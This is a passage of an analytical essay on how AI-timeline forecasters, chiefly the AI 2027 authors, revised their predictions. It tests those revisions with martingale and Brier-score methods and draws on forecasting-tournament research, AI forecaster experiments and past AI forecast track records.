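There is less evidence about the other authors' forecasts. In July 2022 Lifland gave transformative AI about a 20% chance by 2036, so his probability for 2027 can't have been higher. In the August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, his 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027 and his median was January 2030. His probability for that milestone by the end of 2027 was therefore between 10% and 50%, and presumably lower for TED-AI. Halstead's 10th percentile and median that August were January 2027 and January 2029, which imply the same limits. If both gave TED-AI less than a 35% chance in August, they must have raised their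 probabilities in November.

Alexander has come closest to publishing two comparable probabilities. He gave a 20% chance in April 2025 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. If both figures refer to the same event, his movement was 0.0025, while his uncertainty rose from 0.16 to 0.1875. Although a five-point change is not erratic, it is excess movement under the test because he moved towards 50%.

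The two figures probably don't refer to quite the same event. The one in five is about the pace of the whole scenario, while the 25% is about AGI by 2027. Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year. Kokotajlo's older forecasts also used different milestones, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Each change of milestone adds apparent movement that doesn't reflect a change of view.

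### The condition of no slowdown

The November range is also conditional on no substantial slowdown, which some of the earlier forecasts may not have been. This condition can change a forecast by several percentage points. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a slowdown delays TED-AI beyond 2027, a 65% probability without a slowdown becomes 58.5% overall.

A conditional probability doesn't have to follow the usual martingale rule. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 if and only if progress is fast and nobody slows it. Suppose also that people slow fast progress half the time and never slow slow progress. There is then a 25% chance of fast progress without a slowdown and a 50% chance of slow progress without one, so the probability of TED-AI given no slowdown is one in three. Once the forecaster learns which kind of progress is happening,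 this conditional probability becomes either 100% or 0%, with equal chances. The forecaster should therefore expect it to rise from one in three to an average of 50%.

The rule still holds if the average covers only futures without a slowdown. But if fast progress makes a slowdown more likely, the published probability can tend to drift upwards even when the forecaster makes no mistake. If fast progress makes a slowdown less likely, as Oscar suspects, the probability can tend to drift downwards.

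### Why one series cannot convict a forecaster

Even if the figures were exact, movement twelve times the reduction in uncertainty would not show that Kokotajlo had reasoned badly. The two are equal only on average over many possible histories, and a rational forecaster will make a large revision after a real surprise, as Lifland and colleagues did after METR's report.

The rise in the illustration isn't very improbable either. By Carlsmith's limit, a forecaster at 30% can assign up to a 46% chance to reaching 65% at some point. If they had given that jump only a 4% chance, they should have expected their forecast to fall by an average of about one and a half percentage points in all other cases.

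Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single series that ends with a known outcome. For a rational forecaster who starts at 40%, their formula gives at most a 5% chance that total movement will exceed about 2.6. The illustrative total will be 0.27 if TED-AI arrives before 2028 and the forecaster goes straight from 65% to 100%, or 0.57 if it doesn't and the forecaster goes straight to zero. Both totals are above the expected 0.24 but far below 2.6, which would take about twenty round trips between 40% and 65% to exceed. The limit is cautious, however, and the true threshold is probably a good deal lower.

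Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A forecaster who reasons consistently from a badly wrong theory of AI progress can pass. A forecaster who jumps from 50% to 95% for no good reason can also pass, because the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is always zero for a revision that starts at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

A fair test would need many events. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. Questions that start at 40% produce an average movement of 0.24 each, so about 13 independent questions would be enough. Adding more authors' forecasts of the same event would help much less, because the authors all read the same METR report. Gaps in the published record matter less, because the equality also holds when readers see a forecaster's probability only occasionally.

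### Why median dates can recede without news

The same test doesn't work for median dates, which AI 2027's forecasters have published more consistently than any other figure. Suppose AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.9^n, which falls to 50% after about 6.6 years. If it hasn't arrived a year later, the median is again 6.6 years away. The median date therefore moves a year later every year, even though the forecaster has learned nothing except that AI hasn't arrived yet.

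The probability of arrival by a fixed date behaves differently:

| Start of year | Median date | Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Mid-2031 | 27.1% |
| 2026 | Mid-2032 | 19% |
| 2027 | Mid-2033 | 10% |

The last column follows the martingale rule. At the start of 2025, there is a 10% chance that AI arrives within the year, which would raise the probability to 100%. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the probability to 19%. The weighted average is 27.1%, the same as the starting probability. The rule doesn't apply to a median date. In this example, the forecaster should expect the median to move about four months later during the first year, even after counting the futures in which AI arrives.

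Unlike a median, an average date follows the rule. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, counting arrival at the end of the year, the average wait is ten years. After one year, there is a 90% chance that the average date has moved one year later and a 10% chance that AI has arrived nine years earlier than the original average, so the expected change is zero.

Even for average dates, readers can't judge whether revisions are too large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be very likely under some pattern of evidence. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, but a date can be decades away, so a small chance of a very late arrival can justify large movements in the average. The expected movement in an average date equals the expected fall in the variance of the possible dates, a measure of how widely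 they are spread. Readers can apply this test only if forecasters publish the variance.

A median can also make a small revision look large. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 49% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and 1% for each year after that. The median is the end of 2031. Lowering the 49% to 44% moves the median five years, to the end of 2036. If the forecaster gave 15% to each year around the median, the same five-point revision would move it by only four months.

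If the forecast event had the same chance of happening each year, the passage of time alone would have moved the authors' median dates later by nine months between April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved by years, so most of the change needs another explanation.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can rationally stay the same number of years away for a while, although critics sometimes mock forecasters for this. The pattern becomes suspicious if it goes on too long. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of it not arriving within twenty years would be only 12%. A forecaster who had waited that long should suspect that the true yearly chance was lower, and their median should then move later by more than a year each year.

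## Whether frequent revision makes forecasts more accurate

A forecaster whose probabilities move by a reasonable amount can still be badly wrong. Testing whether revision improves accuracy requires many forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known. The best record comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, and could revise them until the question closed. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won, has published its data.

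The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### How often and how far people revised

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. Half of the 481 questions stayed open for 81 days or less. The researchers counted each person's forecasts per question and averaged the size of the changes. For example, someone gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power by some date, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. That person has made three forecasts, because the repeated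 25% is counted separately as a confirmation. The average change is (20 + 36)/2 = 28 percentage points. On average, people in the study made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 points.

The researchers measured people's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. Both frequent and small revisions went with better scores. An untrained person with average habits scored 0.18. Making 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7 went with a score of about 0.165, and so did making changes of 10 points instead of 20. People with both habits did best:

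| Revisions | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.197 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 |
| Small and frequent | 0.146 |

About 85% of the gap between the best and worst groups came from discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. The rest came from calibration, or how closely the probabilities matched how often the events happened.

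People who revised often started no better than anyone else, but their last forecasts were much more accurate, so frequent revision may be how they got closer to the right answer. Small revisions are mostly a sign that someone started near the right answer, since the people who made them were already more accurate in their first forecasts.

Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes made the final scores up to 4% worse, and changes 20–30% larger made them 0.3% better. On average, people had reacted to news slightly too little, so these results don't support deliberately making smaller revisions.

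Their forecasts still moved more than the test for excess movement allows. Both findings can be true, because overconfident first forecasts cause a lot of movement later. Suppose someone gives 10% to events that have a 40% chance, and ignores all news until the outcomes are known. The average movement is then 0.33, although the starting uncertainty was only 0.09.

### Whether revising causes the accuracy

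Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked for what predicts accuracy among 743 of the tournament's forecasters, who answered up to 199 questions over two years. The strongest predictor was the number of forecasts a person made per question, which had a correlation of −0.49 with their accuracy score (lower scores are better). The correlation was −0.30 for time spent thinking about a question, −0.30 for working in a team and −0.23 for results on a test of abstract reasoning.

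But frequent revisers differ from other forecasters in many ways. In Atanasov's study they logged in more, opened more news links and knew more about politics. They may have been accurate because they read more, and their revisions may have been just a by-product of that reading. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that intelligent and knowledgeable people may enjoy forecasting more and so put more effort into it.

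Frequent revisers also had an advantage that required no news, because anyone who returned to a question could adjust the probability for the time that had passed. In 73% of the questions Atanasov's team studied, timing mattered and the outcome was no change. For example, if a president is still in power in May, the probability that they will lose power by June should usually be lower than it was in January.

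The tournament also rewarded prompt revision, because it scored the forecast that stood on each day. Suppose decisive news arrives on day 50 of a 100-day question about an event that later happens. Someone who moves from 50% to 90% that day averages 0.13 (lower is better), while someone who makes the same change on day 90 averages 0.23. Rewarding promptness is fair, but the score on a single question can mislead. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of one model that forecasts 70% and later 30%, and another that forecasts 30% throughout. If each of the first model's forecasts stands for half the time and the event happens, the first model scores 0.29 and the second 0.49, although the second reached the final forecast of 30% sooner. Identifying who revises well therefore requires an average over many questions.

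Mellers and her colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters in the tournament to training and to teams, which let them test whether these caused accuracy to improve. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and update on new information. It improved accuracy by 8–10%. Trained people also made changes that were 12% smaller and revised 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could be chance. The researchers concluded in Scientific American that people can learn techniques for updating their beliefs.

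Atanasov estimates that smaller changes account for 29% of the training's benefit, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 55%. More frequent revision accounts for 17%, with an interval that includes zero. These estimates are weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers randomly assigned who received training, but not how people revised their forecasts. If the training mainly improved people's first forecasts, they would have had less to correct afterwards, and the smaller changes would be a result of their accuracy. Researchers could test the effect of frequency directly by telling some people to revisit their forecasts every week and others every month.

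### Experiments with AI forecasters

Researchers have come closer to that test with AI models, which can forecast past events without access to the outcomes. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events from spring 2026. For each forecast, a model could search only the news published by that date. All the models forecast each event on the same dates, so diligence had no effect on how often they revised.

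The models' average Brier score improved by about 10% between the first third of an event and the last third. When the same models had no research tools, revisiting a question did not improve their forecasts. The gains were largest on dates when the models recorded more new evidence. The 10% may overstate the benefit of an ordinary revision, because the researchers favoured dates with a lot of news or large movements in betting odds. Every model was less accurate than the betting market.

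When the models could carry notes from one date to the next, their research took fewer resources, but only six of the 12 made better forecasts. Notes can also do harm. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) observed models treating their own earlier reasoning as established fact and becoming overconfident.

In FutureSim, the models followed 330 questions from January to March 2026 and chose what to revise and when. All of them got better at picking the most likely outcome, but Qwen3.6 Plus's probabilities got worse over time when it ran in its recommended software. GLM 5.1 revised least and did poorly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved a lot from a weak start. These comparisons have the same problem as those between people, because a better model may also choose better moments to revise.

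*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested how strongly small open models react to news, using 1,613 pairings of a forecasting question with a news item. The models often moved in the same direction as human forecasters on the website Metaculus, but by much less. The largest model had only eight billion parameters, so the result is poor evidence about leading models. The study also compared the models with the human forecasters rather than with actual outcomes, so a model would score worse for being right when the humans were wrong.

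*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that rewrites a summary of its beliefs as it searches for evidence. On 400 past questions, it did better than the leading methods its designers compared it with. Its accuracy fell when the designers had it estimate likelihood ratios and apply Bayes's rule explicitly. Bayes's rule gives accurate results only if those ratios are accurate. Anyone trying to calculate how much to revise a forecast after METR's report on Anthropic would also have to estimate them well.

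### Bias, information and noise

Two people can revise equally often and by equal amounts, one because of evidence and the other because of passing moods. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical method for telling them apart, the BIN model. The paper introduces the model with forecasts of whether two coin tosses will both be heads, which has a 25% chance.

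| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees neither toss | 25% | 0.19 |
| Sees the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.25 |
| Sees neither toss and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.20 |

Someone who sees the first toss and someone who sees the unrelated toss both move from 25% to either 50% or 0%, so their revisions look the same. But the first toss provides information, which improves the score by 0.0625, while the unrelated toss provides only noise, which worsens it by the same amount. A forecaster who moves with the mood of the moment is also responding to noise. The last forecaster in the table has a bias, an error in a consistent direction.

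For real events, the model imagines a hidden quantity Z* that adds up every signal bearing on the event, including signals that haven't appeared yet. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster perceives some other quantity, Z, and bases a probability on it. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The covariance measures how much Z and Z* vary together, so noise is the variation in the forecaster's impressions that is unrelated to the outcome. Information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect foresight.

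Satopää and his colleagues applied this to tournament forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They set up the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. A positive bias therefore meant that forecasters tended to expect too much change.

| | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
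| Individuals with training | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Individuals without training (questions shared with superforecasters) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Training worked almost entirely by making people's judgements less erratic. It gave them no more information and hardly changed their bias, although its designers had meant it to reduce bias. Superforecasters were the top 2% of each year's forecasters, who then worked together in teams. In the model, lower noise accounts for about half of their advantage in accuracy, lower bias for about a third, and more information for the rest. Part of this is selection, since an erratic forecaster is unlikely to finish in the top 2%, but that selection doesn't affect the training result.

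Forecasters can revise more often and still produce less noisy forecasts. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points, while forecasters in Atanasov's main sample made 2.0 and changed them by 20.

Averaging several people's forecasts also reduces noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. But it cancels only the errors that people don't share. If moods push three forecasters off by 15 points each, independently and in random directions, their average will typically be off by about 9 points. If the same mood pushes all three in the same direction, their average will be off by 15. The AI 2027 forecasters work together and react to the same reports, so averaging their dates would reduce noise less than averaging strangers' dates.

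### How far this applies to AI milestones

Nobody could use the BIN model to tell whether Kokotajlo's revisions contain more information than noise. Each comparison in the tournament used between 87 and 191 questions and dozens of forecasters. Satopää and colleagues say that separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is difficult and arguably impossible. AI 2027 forecasts a handful of milestones, and the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI were all still in the future when its November 2026 update came out.

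The milestones also depend on each other. The BIN model assumes that events are independent, which was roughly true of questions about Syria and bond yields. If AI research speeds up, every AI milestone comes sooner, so a forecaster who was wrong about one will probably be wrong about the rest. Likewise, ten good results on AI milestones may come from a single correct judgment about the speed of research. Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other give about as much information on a forecaster's average error as 1.4 independent forecasts.

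People learn to forecast through practice and feedback. In the study by Mellers and her colleagues, the average participant answered 121 questions and saw their score change whenever a question closed. The researchers contrast these participants with Tetlock's earlier experts, who forecast events up to five years ahead and had a weak record. Someone who revises forecasts well over three months may not be able to do so over five years.

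Change was also rare in the tournament, happening in only about a fifth of the questions that Satopää's team analysed. Most groups overestimated how often it would happen, so a habit of doubting dramatic predictions would have improved their scores. The same habit would have hurt forecasts of AI over the past two years, when progress was faster than most forecasters expected. Atanasov's team found a much weaker link between small revisions and accuracy on questions that ended in change or in which timing didn't matter. That weaker link could have been chance, though only 165 people had answered enough of those questions to be included.

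The finding most likely to apply to AI 2027 is that revision helps when there is new evidence. When METR publishes a new measurement, AI 2027's authors can learn from it. In a quarter without new evidence, a change of a few months is more likely to be noise, and they may be tempted to make one because they update quarterly.

The tournament is a poor guide to the adjustments forecasters make to their models' results, such as Halstead's change from 70% to 60% in August 2026. Atanasov and his colleagues cite research on company experts who adjusted computer forecasts. Small adjustments made the forecasts less accurate and large ones made them more accurate, perhaps because the experts made many of the small ones just to look attentive.

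### When a single large revision is right

Small revisions work well when the world changes gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, where the public learns almost nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once. METR's report on Anthropic was similar, because it drew on data that outsiders had never seen. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the old trend is also a bad starting point for a forecast.

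Revising a forecast too slowly worsens its expected Brier score. If the right probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is worse by (p − q)². Suppose a report justifies moving from 20% to 60%, and the forecaster moves 10 points a month, starting at once. The penalty is 0.09 in the first month, 0.04 in the second and 0.01 in the third, a total of 0.14 that the forecaster would have avoided by moving to 60% immediately.

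But if the report justified only 30%, jumping to 60% adds 0.09 to the expected squared error every month until the forecaster corrects it. A forecaster who thinks 30% and 60% are equally likely to be the right reading should go straight to the average, 45%. The evidence should determine the size of the revision, with no preference for small or large steps.

In the tournament, people who made large revisions tended to be inaccurate, but the link was almost three times as strong for their first forecasts as for their last. If the same pattern holds for Lifland, the size of his November 2026 revision is a better reason to doubt his August forecast than his revised one.

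## The track record of AI forecasts and how to score the AI 2027 revisions

Nobody can score Lifland's November revision yet, but many other forecasts about AI can now be checked. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would improve, but there are enough exceptions that a forecaster can't expect to do better just by moving every date closer.

### How AI forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Another 421 people answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025 about the year ahead, and Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Most worked in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines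 to outdo people at every task by 2030. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel in August 2025 and compared several groups' forecasts with events in October 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Gold-level AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
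| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest survey, early 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey, early 2025 | Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
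| AI Digest survey, early 2025 | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey, early 2025 | Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Todd, August 2025 | Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

On four AI questions in the tournament, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters did not beat two rules that need no judgement, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The group's median forecast was much more accurate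 than a typical member's, but there is no good evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The AI Digest's forecasters did well on benchmarks but badly on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even someone who started from the true figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

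AI had improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He attributes his errors to this compromise, because the faster trend continued. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Greenblatt judged that autumn that this hadn't happened, though the measure was hard to interpret.

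Todd also counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. In the story, the leading company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But the story moves faster than its authors' median forecasts, so this result supports the story's timeline more than the forecasts they believed.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that went out of date within two months. On 14 January, her median prediction was that by the end of the year AI would succeed at about half of the coding tasks that take a human 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles for this time horizon were 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated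 about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching her median would then take only one doubling in ten months, and the time horizon had been doubling at least twice as fast as that.

By 5 March she was guessing more than 100 hours. Nothing had yet proved her January forecast wrong. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because its test suite contains few long tasks. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 tasks that should take a human more than eight hours, which was a good reason to revise.

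*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes calibration easier to check. For each of five fields, including mathematics and video, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Judging the results still takes some interpretation. For example, one of the easier tasks was to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, but it took about 112,000 steps.

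Older forecasts don't all show the same bias. Six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that on the whole they neither overestimated nor underestimated progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, was too optimistic about AI revenue, which it expected to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, written in spring 2026, put the best figure at $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't bad. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says the essay's clearest miss was its prediction that openly available models would fade.

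Accuracy over a year or two is also a weak guide to whose long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 outcomes about as well as those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is the forecast that did most for his reputation. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten sums it up as "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) went through the first three years and picked out 35 predictions:

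| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 graded predictions in the 2021 story, 19 were right, with the share falling from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. That is impressive for a story written in 2021, but the grading took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was not an independent reviewer. Some of the predictions were easy to satisfy, such as "the hype is building" in 2022.

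Another grader might also have reached different verdicts. The evaluation lists the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models as one of the most impressive. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) described the same prediction to Kokotajlo as a miss, because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

Kokotajlo admitted to Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. The chip shortage got worse in 2024, although the essay predicted it would ease. He had also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate territories, one run by a Christian coalition with its own email and social network. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, although nobody outside the platforms and bot farms has good data.

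Kokotajlo's most instructive error concerns AI agents. He correctly expected them around 2025, but thought companies would produce them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and that people would play video games with their AI assistants by 2026. Companies instead trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. Processing video was expensive, and he says a rough calculation of costs and revenue would have warned him. A scenario can therefore be right about what arrives and when but wrong about how it is developed, though Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get the exact years right.

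A bigger problem is that people are judging this essay because it turned out well. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop he organised with Katja Grace, as *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* records, and other participants wrote their own stories. In *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), AI Impacts says it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios. Suppose 20 people each write a story, and each story has a 10% chance of being this accurate by luck. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Readers who hear only about the successful story will think its author has more foresight than the evidence supports.

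Kokotajlo anticipated part of this in the essay, where he says he expects reality to diverge from his story quickly and challenges critics to produce one of their own from 2021 that is as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair reply to someone who mocks the misses, but it doesn't solve the selection problem, because very few people wrote such stories. It would be better to grade every story from the workshop by the same rules. Collections such as *2025 in AI predictions* also help, because they record many people's forecasts before anyone knows which will prove accurate. That collection includes a forecast that AGI is more likely than not in 2026 and a suggestion that the AI bubble will burst that year.

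AI 2027 is less exposed to this problem because it was famous before anyone could check it. But it forecasts an intelligence explosion, which nothing in the earlier record tests. The 2021 essay covers the path from text predictors to chatbots and agents. When asked how far the essay's success should move a sceptic, Kokotajlo said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

### How to score a revision

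All these results score forecasts, not revisions. A forecaster can score better than everyone else even after a revision that made their own forecast worse. If someone lowers an event's probability from 80% to 60% and the event happens, their final forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 for a crowd that said 50%, but worse than the 0.04 they would have scored by staying at 80%.

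Testing revisions requires keeping every dated version of the forecast unchanged, scoring them all on the same questions once those resolve, and averaging the scores, weighted by how long each version was current. Comparing that average with the first forecast's score shows whether revising helped. A comparison with a simple trend line shows whether the forecaster's judgement added anything. A comparison with a crowd forecast that has its own dated revisions shows whether the forecaster handled the news better than other people who saw it.

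In an invented example, three people give an event a 40% chance at the start of a year, and the question resolves at the end of it. One never revises. The second moves to 70% after six months. The third drops to 20% for six months in the middle of the year and then goes back to 40%. Their average Brier scores are:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
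| Rises to 70% halfway through | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| Falls to 20% for six months, then returns to 40% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the event happens, the rise to 70% improved the forecaster's score and the temporary drop to 20% hurt it, though comparing only the first and last forecasts would miss the effect of the drop. If the event doesn't happen, the drop improved the score. But if 40% was the right probability all along, the drop makes the expected Brier score worse, at 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26, compared with 0.24 for staying at 40%.

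Trend lines vary in how hard they are for forecasters to beat. Extrapolating a trend was more accurate than the tournament's individual forecasters, but it did badly in 2026. In late 2025, Greenblatt calculated that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 if METR's trend continued. According to Todd, AI reached that level in April.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the obvious choice of crowd to compare against, and it keeps its forecasts in dated waves. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, so the AI 2027 team wasn't alone in revising upwards that spring. To earn credit for the revision, the team would need to have made it earlier than the panel or by a more accurate amount.

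The AI Futures Project keeps much of the record this test needs, with Kokotajlo's full forecast of 16 August 2026 and dated medians going back to 2018. Other people's summaries are a poor substitute. 凤凰网 says in the introduction to its article on the November update that the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved five months earlier. The forecast had actually moved much further, and five months was how far AI's effect on research had got ahead of the scenario.

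### The move to later dates and its reversal

Nobody can yet score the authors' move to later dates in 2025 or their return to earlier ones in 2026, but a trial calculation shows what the score will depend on. Take the illustrative probabilities used earlier for Kokotajlo on Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by the end of 2027. They start at 40% in April 2025, fall to 20% by January 2026, climb back to 30% by August and end at 65% or 35% in November. Suppose he makes no more changes, and TED-AI either arrives at the very end of 2027 or doesn't arrive by then. The average scores over the 33 months are:

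| | TED-AI arrives | TED-AI doesn't arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 forecast, never revised | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| All revisions, ending at 65% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| All revisions, ending at 35% | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Both ends of the authors' published range for November are consistent with the record, but switching from one to the other reverses the result in each column. The November forecast affects the scores this much because it would be in effect for 14 of the 33 months. Over the first 19 months alone, the later dates score 0.50 against 0.36 for the unrevised forecast if TED-AI arrives, and 0.09 against 0.16 if it doesn't.

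A bad score wouldn't prove that the move to later dates was a mistake. It would be a mistake if the evidence available in 2025 already favoured earlier dates and people who used that evidence properly did better on many questions. There is some case for calling it a mistake, because the faster trend since 2024 was visible and Todd says he had stopped discounting it by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo moved to 2030 in November 2025.

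The August 2025 revision looks more like a fair response to the evidence. Greenblatt argued at the time that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. He calculated that if time horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would need four more years, until the second half of 2029, to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo's median became the end of 2029. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, so forecasters could not have noticed it in August. It had begun by November, but most of the evidence for it was inside the company.

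One way to check whether the revision to later dates was reasonable is to show judges only what was public in August 2025 and ask them which way to revise. Human judges would find it hard to ignore what happened next, but an AI model whose training data ends before August 2025 would not have that information. If most such judges moved to later dates, the reasoning behind the revision was ordinary good practice, whatever the outcome.

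A forecaster can respond fairly to the evidence and still be unlucky. Events with a 30% chance do happen, and a single occurrence doesn't show that 30% was too low. Repeated misses are harder to blame on luck. If a forecaster gives 30% to twenty unrelated events and twelve of them happen, the forecasts were too low.

Later forecasts can't show whether a revision was right, because they are only more forecasts. In August 2026 Lifland was glad to have forecast a later date than his old model did, but his own November forecast made the old model look better. FutureSearch, which had forecast 2032, observed that AI 2027's forecasters had moved much closer to its date, but the April update then moved them about a year and a half in the opposite direction.

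### Obstacles to a fair test

The milestones in AI 2027 are likely to come early or late together, so scoring them all provides little more evidence than scoring one. Adding questions about espionage, Chinese policy or public opinion would help, although they test a different kind of judgement.

The milestones have also changed, which makes the older statements especially hard to score. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within the next three years, a period that ends in early 2027. Whether AGI counts as having arrived by then could depend on whether the judge uses the project's current definition or one of Kokotajlo's older ones.

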